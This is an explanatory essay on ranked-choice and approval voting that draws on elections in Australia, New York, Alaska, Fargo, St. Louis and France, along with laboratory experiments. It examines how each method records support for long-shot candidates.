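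Australia has the longest experience with ranked-choice voting. It has used the method for parliamentary elections since 1918, according to Dellis and Kröger. Voters in House of Representatives elections must rank every candidate, so nearly every valid ballot still counts in the final round. Candidates outside Labor and the Liberal–Country coalition received about 2% of first preferences in 1951 and about a third in 2025. The Greens received about 12% in 2025 but won only one of 150 seats, so a party can have a large recorded following for years without winning many seats. First preferences also help small parties directly, because candidates who receive at least 4% of them qualify for public funding.

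Australian voters can still face the problem in the example. In the Melbourne seat of Macnamara in 2022, Labor, the Greens and the Liberals each took roughly 30% of first preferences. Labor reached the final count and beat the Liberals comfortably. If Labor had finished third, its preferences would probably have elected the Green candidate, and Liberal supporters who preferred Labor to the Greens would have regretted ranking the Liberals first.

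### New York's 2025 mayoral primary

In New York City's Democratic mayoral primary in June 2025, voters could rank up to five of eleven candidates. Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, led most polls for much of the race. Zohran Mamdani, a state legislator and democratic socialist, began with support in the low single digits and caught up only near election day.

Much of the published analysis is in FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting in New York City's 2025 Primaries*. Other people can check its counts against the city's cast vote record, but its interpretations deserve the caution due to any campaigner's account of its own cause. The main stages of the count were:

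| Candidate | First choices | Last three candidates | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | 43.82% | 46.41% | 56.39% |
| Cuomo | 36.12% | 39.17% | 43.61% |
| Brad Lander | 11.26% | 14.41% | out |

Mamdani led from the first round, and FairVote accepts that ranking may not have changed the winner. The ballots don't show whether he would have done better in a plurality contest, because left-wing voters would have switched to him from Lander, the city's comptroller, or worse, because early supporters who thought he had no chance would have left him.

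Ranked ballots show how much support a first-choice count misses. In New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, voters ranked at least two candidates on 78% of ballots and used all five places on 48%. Lander had 11% of first choices, but 74% of Mamdani's voters put him in their top three. Those two groups make up about 44% of all voters, before counting anyone else who ranked him in their top three. Lander would also have beaten Cuomo in a two-way vote, as would Adrienne Adams, the council speaker, who had only 4% of first choices.

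Some of the lower rankings Lander received reflect tactics as well as liking. Just before early voting began, he and Mamdani endorsed each other and asked their supporters to rank them both. Afterwards, 65% of Mamdani's voters ranked Lander second, and 40% of Lander's ranked Mamdani second. When Lander was eliminated, 61% of his votes went to Mamdani, 20% to Cuomo and 19% to neither. Lander and Mamdani had similar politics, so many of their voters would have ranked them together anyway, and FairVote acknowledges that the effect of such endorsements is hard to measure.

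Voters did not follow every endorsement. Jessica Ramos, a progressive state senator, endorsed Cuomo, who did not endorse her back. Only 25% of her first-choice ballots ended up with him, while 27% ended up with Mamdani. In the primary for Manhattan borough president, Calvin Sun and Keith Powers endorsed each other. When Sun was eliminated, 34% of his ballots went to Powers, 24% went to the front-runner, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, and 42% went to nobody.

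FairVote says that ranking let 159,619 people back their real favourite in the mayoral race and still help to choose between Mamdani and Cuomo. That figure counts ballots that ranked someone else first and one of the two finalists lower down. Plurality voting would have denied all these voters a say between the finalists only if they had all still voted for their first choice. Many would surely have switched to Mamdani or Cuomo. This strengthens the case for ranking as a way to record support, because a plurality count would have hidden those voters' favourites.

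The general election that November used plurality voting. The Republican Curtis Sliwa came under heavy public pressure to withdraw in favour of Cuomo, who was now running as an independent, and finished with about 7%. Nobody can tell from that total how many people liked Sliwa best.

### Alaska in November 2026

In November 2026, Alaskans used ranked-choice voting while also voting on whether to keep it. Ballot Measure 2 would have brought back party primaries and general elections in which voters choose one candidate (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). A similar attempt in 2024 had failed by fewer than a thousand votes. This time voters rejected repeal by 54% to 46% (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote).

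In two of the three statewide races, a candidate won a majority of first choices, so there was no second round. The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins became governor with 51%, and Peltola won the Senate seat with 50.14%. In the House race, nobody won a majority of first choices, and Begich beat the independent Bill Hill by 51.35% to 48.65% after transfers.

The Senate race also tested how the system handles a candidate who might split the vote by accident or design. The Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, shared the ballot with a retired teacher from Petersburg of the same name. The New York Times reported that Peltola's campaign had recruited the teacher, which all those accused denied. The Alaska Beacon had not verified the claim, but its *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reported that state investigators were still working on the case. The risk of a split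 vote looked serious for a while. *Ranked-Choice Twist* (Hanson, 2026) reported that on 8 November, with many ballots still to count, Peltola led the senator by 637 votes and the second Sullivan had 3,600.

The certified totals in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) show that the second Sullivan received 4,765 votes and Peltola led by 12,521, so she would have won even if all his votes had gone to the senator. The senator conceded on 24 November.

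In another FairVote analysis, *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, Hutchinson (2026) found that 34% of the teacher's supporters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola and 43% ranked neither. Of those who preferred Peltola, 73% also put the Democrat first for governor. Hutchinson concludes that many were Democratic-leaning people casting some kind of protest vote. The rankings do not explain the 43% who ranked neither. Under plurality voting, the teacher's 4,765 votes would have looked like Republican votes lost to a confusing ballot, and nobody could have shown otherwise.

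### Ballots that run out

A ranked ballot protects a long shot's supporter only if that voter also ranks other candidates. Once every candidate a voter ranked has been eliminated, the ballot is exhausted and has no effect on the final round. In the New York contests that went beyond the first round, 5.6% of ballots were exhausted. On about another 14.5%, voters ranked one of the two finalists below a first choice who had been eliminated.

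Ranking matters most to voters whose first choice is eliminated, and in Alaska's House race many of their ballots transferred to neither finalist. The Democrat Eric Hafner and the Libertarian Jim McDermott were eliminated before the final round. Huang reports that 45% of Hafner's ballots transferred to Hill and 6% to Begich, so about half went to neither. For McDermott, the figures were 34% and 29%, so 37% went to neither.

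Those missing preferences may have been numerous enough to change the result. An early unofficial count in Hanson's *The Alaska Race That's Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest* (2026) gave Hafner about 21,800 first choices and Begich a final lead of about 8,000. Roughly 10,700 of Hafner's ballots therefore ran out. If they had split like Hafner's other ballots, Hill would have gained about 8,200 votes on Begich, roughly enough to wipe out the lead. But voters who rank only one candidate often differ from those who rank more, and some of these voters may have disliked both finalists, so this calculation is not evidence that Hill was more popular.

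Deshpande and colleagues filled in the missing rankings on exhausted ballots in 110 elections, using several models of what the voters might have wanted. In 107 of the elections, this was very unlikely to change the winner.

Voters may also rank few candidates because they have nothing to gain by ranking more. In Alaska's race for governor, only 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's voters ranked a second candidate. He was the only Democrat and a front-runner, so his supporters did not need a second choice. More than 67% of those who put a Republican first also ranked someone else, after Republican politicians had urged them to rank the whole party. There was a similar contrast in New York, where 91% of Mamdani's voters ranked at least two candidates but only 55% of Cuomo's did. Cuomo had said that he ranked only himself.

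People who back a front-runner and also like a long shot often rank only the front-runner, so their ballots don't record their support for the long shot. This doesn't affect the long shot's first-choice total, but it lowers its total of second and third choices. Campaign advice can raise or lower that total a great deal without changing what anyone thinks.

### Does adoption raise a long shot's first-choice share?

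The incentives under ranked-choice voting suggest that it should reveal more support for candidates thought unable to win, since voters risk so little by ranking a weak favourite first. This is difficult to show, because a place that adopts ranked-choice voting usually changes in other ways too, and different candidates stand at each election.

Comparisons between single elections are close to useless for judging how ranked choice affects minor candidates. Huang compares Alaska's House race, where candidates outside the top two took nearly 11% of first choices, with Ohio's 2026 Senate race, where 4.9% of voters chose a Libertarian or an independent socialist under plurality. But in Alaska's Senate race, held on the same day under the same ballot rules, candidates outside the top two took only about 4%, less than in Ohio. In 2016, when Alaska still used plurality, such candidates took about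 a quarter of the Senate vote, so a comparison starting there would suggest that ranked choice had made minor candidates less popular.

Before-and-after comparisons of many elections are better but have the same weakness. Deshpande and colleagues report that the average winning margin fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska between 2020 and 2024. They say the comparison is not causal. The margin also measures how close an election was, so it would shrink if two major candidates ran a closer race, even if long shots gained no first-place votes.

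In *Running Towards Rankings*, Jonathan Colner compared American cities that adopted ranked-choice voting with cities that did not, and found that more candidates stood at first but the increase soon faded. Extra candidates can raise the combined share of long shots even if voters are no more willing to support any one of them. A survey experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the list of candidates constant. Simmons, Gutierrez and Transue ran one in 2022, randomly assigning American voters a ballot type, and found more support for third-party candidates among people who could rank. But survey participants do not decide who governs, so they have less reason than real voters to abandon a favourite under plurality, and the experiment may understate the difference. A French online study compared the first choices of the same people under different rules.

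Australia's results make it hard to isolate the effect of ranked ballots on support for small parties. The share of first preferences going outside the two main groups rose from about 2% to about a third, even though voters ranked candidates throughout. For much of the last century, Australians could put a small party first at little risk, but very few did.

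## Approval voting and what an approval means

Ranked-choice voting makes it safe to rank most long shots first, but not all of them. Under approval voting, marking a favourite never gives the voter a worse result, as long as a single count decides the election. But voters still have to decide how many other options to approve, and anyone who reads the totals has to decide what those approvals mean.

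### Why marking a favourite is safe

Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn set out the argument in 1978. Suppose a voter is about to hand in a ballot that leaves out their favourite, F. Keep everyone else's ballots the same and add a mark for F. F's total rises by one, the other totals do not change, and one of four things happens:

- If F was already winning, it still wins.
- If F was tied for first place, it now wins outright.
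- If F was one mark behind the leader, it now ties and may win.
- If F was two or more marks behind, nothing changes.

Adding an approval for F, the option a voter likes best, either leaves the result the same or changes the winner to F. The voter therefore does at least as well by approving F as by leaving it off, however others vote. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani point out in *Voting under time pressure* (2022) that one approval does not detract from another. By similar reasoning, nobody gains by approving the option they like least.

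Favourite betrayal therefore never helps a voter under approval voting, although it sometimes does under ranked-choice voting. The proof fails where the count only picks finalists, as in St. Louis, Missouri. There, approving L could put L in the final instead of M, and L might lose to R when M would have won.

### How many other options to mark

Myerson and Weber's formula for the value of a plurality vote also gives the value of each mark on an approval ballot. A plurality voter can cast only one vote and should choose the most valuable, while an approval voter should make every mark that has a positive value.

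In the earlier example, one voter rates L at 10, M at 6 and R at 0. This voter gains 14 by approving L and 44 by approving M, but loses by approving R, and so should approve L and M. The voter who rates M at only 2 should also approve both, and no longer has to give up a say in the choice between M and R.

A tie between M and R was eight times as likely there as any tie involving L, so approving M is worth 9m − 10, where m is the voter's rating of M. Only voters who rate M below about 1.1 out of 10 gain by leaving it off. If a tie between L and M were as likely as one between M and R, the cut-off would rise to 5. Intensity of feeling therefore still matters, but much less than under plurality.

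Few voters will do this sum, and the French economist Jean-François Laslier showed that in a large electorate a much simpler rule gives nearly the same answer. His leader rule has two parts:

1. Approve every option you prefer to the expected winner.
2. Approve the expected winner only if you prefer it to its main rival.

The rule works because a tie for first place almost always involves the expected winner. A mark for L matters mainly if L ties with the expected winner, so the voter only needs to decide which of those two they prefer. A mark for the expected winner matters mainly if that option ties with the runner-up.

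Applied to the hundred voters, the rule produces these ballots:

| Voters | Order of preference | If they expect M to win and R to come second | If they expect R to win and M to come second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | L, M, R | L and M | L and M |
| 8 | M, L, R | M | M and L |
| 13 | M, R, L | M | M |
| 45 | R, M, L | R | R |
| Totals | | L 34, M 55, R 45 | L 42, M 55, R 45 |

M wins in both cases, so the forecast that R will win is wrong. The only forecast that comes true when all hundred voters act on it puts M first and R second. Under plurality voting, a forecast that M could not win would have come true because voters acted on it. Laslier proved that in his model the Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins whenever voters follow the rule and their forecast is right. Matías Núñez later found a counterexample under different assumptions about voters' uncertainty.

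L's total is the number of people who prefer L to the expected winner, whatever L's own chance of winning. That is 34 people if M is expected to win and 42 if R is. Both are far above the zero that L can receive under plurality, but the total still depends on who is expected to win. The eight voters who like M best and L second approve L only when they expect R to win, because if they expect M to win, approving L could only help L beat M.

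A long shot can also get few approvals because voters like the leader even more. Someone who rates the leader at 10 and the long shot at 9 should withhold approval from the long shot, as should someone who rates it at 0.

### When two allied camps need each other

A bullet vote approves only one option, although the rule allows more. If all 34 of L's supporters cast bullet votes and the other voters also mark only their favourites, the totals are R 45, L 34 and M 21, so R wins, as under plurality. L's supporters would have been better off also marking M, which would have defeated R.

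L had no chance in that example, so its supporters had no good reason to withhold approval from M. The choice is harder when either L or M could win. Suppose the 13 voters who ranked M, R, L put L second instead. Then 34 people like L best, 21 like M best, and all 55 prefer either one to R.

| | M's 21 supporters mark both | M's 21 supporters mark only M |
|---|---|---|
| L's 34 supporters mark both | L 55, M 55, R 45 | L 34, M 55, R 45 |
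| L's 34 supporters mark only L | L 55, M 21, R 45 | L 34, M 21, R 45 |

Each camp does best if it marks only its own option while the other camp marks both. If both camps mark only their own, R wins. R can win even if only some voters do this. If ten people in each camp leave off the other camp's option, all three options tie on 45, and if eleven do, R wins by one.

The political scientist Jack Nagel named this the Burr dilemma in 2007, after the American presidential election of 1800. At that time, each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes, and the winning party's electors all voted for both Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr. The two tied, so the House of Representatives had to choose between them. Nagel argued that approval voting is prone to such ties.

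Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, reply that voters who decide for themselves will not all mark both. If everyone else in the two camps marks both, R is already beaten, and one more voter's ballot can only decide between L and M, so that voter should mark only their favourite. If nobody else marks both, R is a serious threat and a second mark becomes valuable. This rules out Burr's exact tie, but each camp must still guess how many voters in the other will mark only their favourite.

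### The divided majority in the laboratory

Bouton and colleagues tested how well people handle this at the University of Bonn, with 432 participants in groups of twelve. The computer secretly picked a red jar or a blue jar and showed each participant one ball drawn from it. In the main version, the ball matched the jar's colour two times in three. The group then voted for red, blue or gray, and the computer added seven or nine votes for gray. Everyone earned 200 cents if the winning colour matched the jar, 110 if the other jar colour won and 20 if gray won. Each group played 100 rounds under a single voting rule.

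Under plurality, with nine votes for gray, a group needed at least ten of its twelve votes on one colour to beat gray outright. All six groups in this condition ended up voting for a single colour whatever balls they saw. Five of the six settled on whichever colour first received more than six votes, which happened in the first or second round. Chance in those first rounds nearly removed the other colour from the count, although about half the balls still pointed to it. In four of the groups, the chosen colour did not win reliably until round 50 or later.

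Under approval voting, participants could mark their own colour and the other one too. They marked both on 23% of ballots when gray had seven votes and on 49% when it had nine, so they used the second mark more when the threat was greater. The average payoffs in the last 50 rounds, in cents, were:

| Votes for gray | Plurality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 138.5 | 184.0 |
| 9 | 147.8 | 169.0 |

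Participants also made fewer clear mistakes under approval voting, even though it gave them more possible ballots. When gray had seven votes, about 4% of approval ballots and 9% of plurality ballots in those rounds were mistakes.

Bouton and colleagues had predicted that each person would sometimes mark one colour and sometimes both. Instead, many participants always marked both, and many others always marked only the colour of their ball. This mix works well. With seven votes for gray, if three people mark both colours and nine mark one, one of the two colours must get at least eight votes and beat gray, while the nine single marks still show which jar is more likely. In that example, 25% of ballots have both colours marked, and the groups averaged 24% in the later rounds.

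The experiment is less informative about rival camps. All twelve participants wanted the colour of the jar to win and differed only in the ball they had seen, so nobody gained by exploiting someone else's second approval. In earlier experiments by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, the two parts of the majority had different favourites. According to Bouton and colleagues, approval voting made it easier for those majorities to unite as well.

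### Enthusiasm or tolerance?

The main objection to approval voting is that an approval doesn't show how much the voter likes the option. An approval from someone who loves an option counts the same as one from someone who can barely tolerate it. A long shot with 30% approval may therefore have many devoted supporters or hardly any.

In a related objection, Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen argued in 1988 that the same opinions can produce very different totals. Suppose each of the hundred voters marks either their favourite alone or their top two. M's total can then be anything from 21 to 100, R's from 45 to 58 and L's from 34 to 42. M can come last or win with everyone's approval, although nobody has misreported a preference. Richard Niemi complained in 1984 that the method "begs voters to behave strategically", since they must choose among several honest ballots.

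What an approval means affects how to interpret experiments on honest voting. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani call an approval ballot sincere if it skips no option the voter prefers to one they marked, so anyone who marks their third choice also marks their first and second. Their 115 participants in Cologne voted in groups of six on four options with known cash payoffs, under both plurality and approval voting. In some rounds, they received a bonus that shrank with every second they took.

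| Share of ballots that were sincere | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Approval | 83.7% | 85.4% |

Time pressure made plurality ballots more sincere, which suggests that people need time to work out when to desert a favourite. The small change under approval voting could easily be chance. Approval voting's looser definition of sincerity does not by itself create the gap between the two rules, because a ballot filled in at random would be sincere about a quarter of the time under either. But it does hide a drop in recorded support for second and third choices. Participants marked 1.86 options on average without time pressure and 1.71 with it, though the hurried ballots were about as sincere.

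About one approval ballot in six was still insincere, although a voter can never gain by leaving off a favourite. Some of these voters may have cared about other people's payoffs. When participants later stated their preferences directly, 15% of their first choices were not the option that paid them most. Measured against these stated preferences, the effect of time pressure on plurality voting was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

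Defenders of approval voting answer the objection about meaning in several ways. If voters follow the leader rule, an approval means precisely that the voter prefers the option to the likely winner. Even if an approval shows only that a voter tolerates an option, that may be exactly what a group needs to know when it wants a decision most members can live with. A plurality vote is also no easier to interpret, since the voter may like the option best, may have abandoned a favorite that seemed unable to win, or may be casting a protest vote.

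Another answer is score voting, which lets voters grade the options. Someone who loves L and tolerates M might give L 20 and M 12 on a scale from 0 to 20. But the count adds up the grades, so each extra point for M has the same small value to the voter, and if the first is worth giving, so is the twentieth. The voter in the earlier example gets the best expected result by giving L and M 20 each and R nothing, which is equivalent to approving L and M.

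The loss from grading honestly is tiny. By giving M 12 instead of 20, this voter loses 40% of the value of a full mark, or about 0.00018 points on their own 10-point scale. Many people will accept that for the chance to express themselves, but those who exaggerate then have more influence than those who don't. L's own supporters can safely give it the top grade, so the grades reliably reveal its enthusiasts. Grades from people who like L but prefer the leader are the most open to distortion, because these voters do best by giving L nothing.

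### Fargo's three approval elections

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting after several crowded elections in which candidates had won with small shares of the vote. *Approval Voting in North Dakota*, a supporters' fact sheet filed with the state legislature, reports that 63.5% voted for the change in November 2018. The city then used approval voting in its 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. The fact sheet also quotes a poll finding from the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, that 69% of voters felt they could support their favourite without worrying about electability.

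Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative, led the effort to ban approval voting. He told MPR News in *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo’s novel voting system* (2026) that it elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. His complaint is a political version of the objection about meaning, since he thinks the method rewards tolerance over conviction. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a first ban in 2023, and the Senate upheld the veto. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed a second in April 2025, as the Marshall Independent reported in *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system*.

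Fargo went back to plurality voting on 9 June 2026. The table compares its mayoral results with those of 2022, using approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *North Dakota Election Results*. Both contests were decided in a single round.

| Finishing place | 2022, approval (share of ballots) | 2026, plurality (share of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Timothy Mahoney 64.6% | Josh Boschee 46.7% |
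| Second | Arlette Preston 32.1% | Michelle Turnberg 27.7% |
| Third | Shannon Roers Jones 24.6% | Denise Kolpack 15.2% |
| Fourth | Hukun Dabar 18.1% | David Piepkorn 8.2% |
| Fifth | Michael Borgie 9.0% | Sekou Sirleaf 2.2% |
| Sixth | Sheri Fercho 6.1% | |
| Seventh | Dustin Elliott 3.8% | |

The trailing candidates did much better in 2022, as expected when voters averaged 1.6 marks each. But the candidates were different, and Mahoney was a sitting mayor while the 2026 seat was open, so the table cannot show how many people hid their support for trailing candidates in 2026. Before the 2026 vote, Eggers warned that such a crowded plurality contest could elect someone with little support. Boschee led by 19 points, so the voting method probably did not decide the winner.

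Comparisons like this also depend on what the percentages measure. *Mahoney, Piepkorn win reelection in City of Fargo races* (WDAY Radio, 2022) reported that Mahoney won with 40% and Preston had 20%. These are shares of all approvals cast, whereas 64.6% and 32.1% are the shares of voters who approved of each candidate. As a share of all approvals, Roers Jones had about 15.5%, nearly the same as Kolpack's 15.2% under plurality.

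The elections for the two seats on the city commission have caused the same confusion. The Marshall Independent contrasted the 2018 winners, on 18% and 16.5%, with the 2024 winners, who had the support of 46% and 44.5% of voters. The earlier figures appear to be shares of votes in an election where each person had two, so the contrast is too strong. Two later elections can be put on the same footing:

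| Commission election | Winners' shares of all marks | Winners' shares of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, approval | 21.0% and 20.2% | 46.3% and 44.5% |
| 2026, up to two votes each | 17.6% and 17.2% | about 31% and 30% |

The 2024 figures come from the vote counts in approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024). The 2026 shares of voters are estimates based on the number of people who voted for mayor. The winners still had broader recorded support under approval voting, but the gap was about 15 points rather than nearly 30. In 2024, voters approved an average of 2.2 candidates for the two seats, so many marked few more names than the old rule allowed.

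### St. Louis and the habit of marking one name

St. Louis uses approval voting in its city primaries, and the top two candidates go on to a final vote. In the 2017 Democratic primary, before the change, Lyda Krewson won with 32%, narrowly ahead of a divided field, according to MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*. Voters adopted approval voting in 2020. The Center for Election Science, which supported that campaign, reports that 69% voted to keep the system in 2022.

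The group's press release, *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election* (2021), compared the first results, in which 57% and 46% of voters approved of the two leaders, with those of earlier winners, who had less than 33%. Part of that rise is automatic, because people could now mark several names. Tishaura Jones, who came first with approvals from 57% of voters, received about 36% of all marks.

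The results of the two mayoral primaries appear in approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* for 2021 and approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* for 2025:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Marks per ballot | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| First | Tishaura Jones 57.0% | Cara Spencer 68.2% |
| Second | Cara Spencer 46.4% | Tishaura Jones 33.2% |
| Third | Lewis Reed 38.6% | Michael Butler 24.9% |
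| Fourth | Andrew Jones 14.4% | Andrew Jones 13.6% |

Andrew Jones, a retired utility executive, finished last both times with almost the same share, even though the leaders changed places and turnout fell. Butler finished third with the approval of a quarter of the voters. A plurality count would probably have shown much less support for him, because only 15.6% of the people who marked Butler marked nobody else. Those voters, about 1,360 people or 3.9% of all ballots, are the only ones whose first choice was certainly Butler. The ballots do not show whether the other 7,300 or so liked him best or merely accepted him.

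By contrast, most supporters of the leading candidates marked only one name (61% of Spencer's and 58% of Tishaura Jones's). The leader rule predicts this for people whose favourite is expected to win. Butler's 24.9% may therefore leave out many people who liked him but preferred Spencer.

The 2025 primary also tested whether allied candidates can persuade their supporters to approve both of them. Tishaura Jones, then the mayor, and Butler, the city's recorder of deeds, had endorsed each other as second choices in February, St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported. Only 20% of Jones's voters also marked Butler. Among Butler's voters, 27% also marked Jones, while 61% marked Spencer, Jones's main opponent. Butler had attacked Jones's record on basic services during the campaign, so many of his supporters may have ignored the endorsement because they wanted to replace her.

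In the 2025 mayoral primary, 67% of all voters marked only one name. Bullet voting was probably even more common further down the ballot. In approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025), voters averaged 1.2 marks for three candidates, so at least 77% marked only one. The third candidate, Celeste Metcalf, still received 25.4%. In the Ward 3 alderman race, voters averaged 1.3 marks, and the third candidate, Inez Bordeaux, received 27.7%.

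People may cast bullet votes because they like only one candidate, because they want to protect a front-runner, or because they have always marked one name. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) separates these motives and calls the habit "dogmatic" bullet voting. In one case, its simulations assume that 29% of people vote this way whatever their preferences. Vote totals don't show which reason applies, but the reason matters for long shots. If habit is the main cause, better ballot instructions could reveal more support for them. If people really like only one candidate, their ballots are accurate and hide no support.

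Widespread bullet voting can also give approval voting the same winner as plurality. In Alaska's 2022 special election, ranked-choice voting eliminated Begich first, although he was the Condorcet winner. Under approval voting, he could have won only if enough supporters of Peltola and Palin had also approved him. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) concludes that Peltola would probably still have won, judging by how few extra candidates voters marked in approval elections in Fargo and St. Louis.

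## The same voters under several rules

Fargo's 2022 and 2026 elections had different candidates, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the voting rule from a change in opinion. Researchers avoid this problem by giving the same people several ballots that list the same candidates but use different voting rules. French teams have done this at every presidential election since 2002, and a 2016 American survey used the same method.

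### Extra ballots at French polling stations

Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003), in *Approval Voting*, describe the first French experiment, held in Gy-les-Nonains, a village with 482 registered voters, and in part of the town of Orsay. The researchers wrote to every registered voter there a week before the election. On election day, people who had just cast their official vote could fill in an approval ballot for the same 16 candidates in a second booth. Of 3,246 voters, 2,597 did so, and they approved 3.15 candidates on average.

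The researchers then estimated that, nationally, 32.9% of voters would have approved of Lionel Jospin and 25.1% would have approved of Jean-Marie Le Pen. In the actual election, Le Pen reached the second round and Jospin did not.

The model behind these estimates gives each candidate a number, λ, for how well that candidate turned approvals into votes. The chance that a voter who approves of candidate c votes for c is λ(c) divided by the sum of λ for everyone the voter approves. Jospin's λ was 0.73. Christiane Taubira, a left-wing candidate who took 2.3% of the official vote, had a λ of 0.08. Someone who approved only these two therefore voted for Taubira with a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.73), or about 10%. This low probability could reflect a preference for Jospin or a belief that Taubira could not win, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

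In 2007 the experiment added graded ballots. *Expérimentation du vote par note et du vote par approbation* (Baujard and Igersheim 2007) reported on it to the French prime minister's office. Eva Joly's support rose from 2.31% to 26.69% in the 2012 experiment, which used approval ballots everywhere and a different graded scale in each of three places.

The participants leaned to the left, so Baujard and colleagues had to correct for this. Among participants, 41.11% said they had voted for the Socialist François Hollande, against 28.63% of voters nationally. The researchers therefore counted each Hollande voter's ballot as about 0.7 of a ballot, and adjusted the other candidates' voters in the same way. This lowered Joly's approval from 32.6% in the raw count to 26.7%. The corrected results for 2012 were:

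| Candidate | Official vote | Approval | Approval among people who voted for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande (Socialist) | 28.63% | 49.44% | 30% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative, sitting president) | 27.18% | 40.47% | 19% |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 17.90% | 27.43% | 12% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (radical left) | 11.10% | 39.07% | 31% |
| François Bayrou (centre) | 9.13% | 39.20% | 33% |
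| Eva Joly (Green) | 2.31% | 26.69% | 25% |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan (right) | 1.79% | 10.69% | 9% |
| Philippe Poutou (far left) | 1.15% | 13.28% | 12% |
| Nathalie Arthaud (far left) | 0.56% | 8.35% | 8% |
| Jacques Cheminade (independent) | 0.25% | 3.32% | 3% |

Almost everyone who voted for a candidate also approved of that candidate, so the totals rose because people who had voted for someone else approved too. The last column shows how many did. In approvals, Joly came within a point of Le Pen, whose official vote was nearly eight times Joly's, and Bayrou and Mélenchon almost caught up with the sitting president.

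*Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election* (Baujard and Lebon, 2020) applied the same correction to 3,812 approval ballots from four places. Before that election, polls put four candidates at 18% to 25% each and showed that the Socialist, Benoît Hamon, would not reach the second round.

| Candidate | Official vote | Approval | Approval among people who voted for someone else |
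|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron (centre) | 24.01% | 47.26% | 32% |
| Marine Le Pen | 21.30% | 28.66% | 10% |
| François Fillon (conservative) | 20.01% | 31.25% | 16% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 19.58% | 40.24% | 26% |
| Benoît Hamon (Socialist) | 6.36% | 37.04% | 33% |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 4.70% | 21.90% | 18% |
| Philippe Poutou | 1.09% | 15.80% | 15% |

Hamon finished third in the approval count, ahead of two of the four candidates whom polls had treated as contenders. He had the approval of 65% of Mélenchon's voters and 54% of Macron's, although many people read his 6.36% of the official vote as a rejection of the Socialist Party.

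Correcting for how the participants voted does not make them typical of other people who voted the same way. Bouveret, Blanch and colleagues acknowledge in *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* that their volunteers were unusually well educated and included too few conservatives. In Strasbourg, according to *Approval with Runoff* (2022), 3% of participants had voted for Le Pen, compared with 21% nationally. Each of those roughly 30 people's ballots would have to count seven times to match her national share. Combining several towns, as Baujard and Lebon did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

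The 2022 results show how much the choice of participants can matter. At two Strasbourg polling stations, the Green candidate Yannick Jadot came fourth in the official count with 6.78%. *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim, 2022) reports that 393 of 864 usable approval ballots (45%) included him and that he came second under every alternative rule. Le Pen fell from third to ninth, tenth or eleventh, depending on the rule. But Mélenchon took 42% of the official vote at these stations, about twice his national share, and Igersheim did not correct for this.

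By contrast, the order of the candidates changed little under two of the alternative rules in the representative survey of the same year. *Élection présidentielle 2022* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2024), which analyses this survey alongside the Strasbourg experiment, suggests a change in voters' views as a reason. Another possible reason is that earlier experiments relied on volunteers in a few places, which may have exaggerated the shifts.

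### Why the totals differ

Approval totals can exceed plurality totals for two reasons, which Baujard and colleagues call mechanical and behavioural. The mechanical reason is that an approval ballot holds more information. Someone who likes Hollande best and Joly second votes sincerely for Hollande under plurality, and the count records nothing for Joly. With the same opinions and motives, that person can also approve Joly on an approval ballot. The behavioural reason is that voters who desert their favourite under plurality stop doing so when the ballot makes it safe to support that candidate.

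Only the behavioural part reflects support that voters held back, and the French evidence suggests that it is by far the smaller part. Baujard and Lebon (2022), in *Not-so-strategic voters*, found that insincere strategic votes were less than 7% of the total in the 2017 experiment. Even if all of those votes had gone to Hamon, he would have had about 13%, far below his 37% approval. Voters who had to choose between supporting their favourite and influencing the result were twice as likely to support their favourite.

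Among the Strasbourg voters who, in the official 2012 vote, chose someone they graded lower than another candidate, about half voted for Hollande. There were few such ballots, but the pattern helps to explain how Hollande could come first both under plurality, where he gained these voters, and under approval, where he gained support as a second choice.

### An American survey with an honest question

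Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed a survey of 2,347 American adults conducted in the last days before the 2016 presidential election. The polling company GfK drew the respondents from its panel, which is designed to represent the adult population. Half saw the four main candidates, and the other half saw nine, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic nomination to Hillary Clinton. Each person voted by plurality, by approval, by ranking up to three candidates, and by scoring every candidate from 0 to 5.

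The survey then asked, "Regardless of their chance of being elected, how much do you honestly want" each candidate to win, again from 0 to 5. Respondents were asked to ignore viability, and no counting rule applied to their answers, so the candidate a person grades highest should be their sincere favourite.

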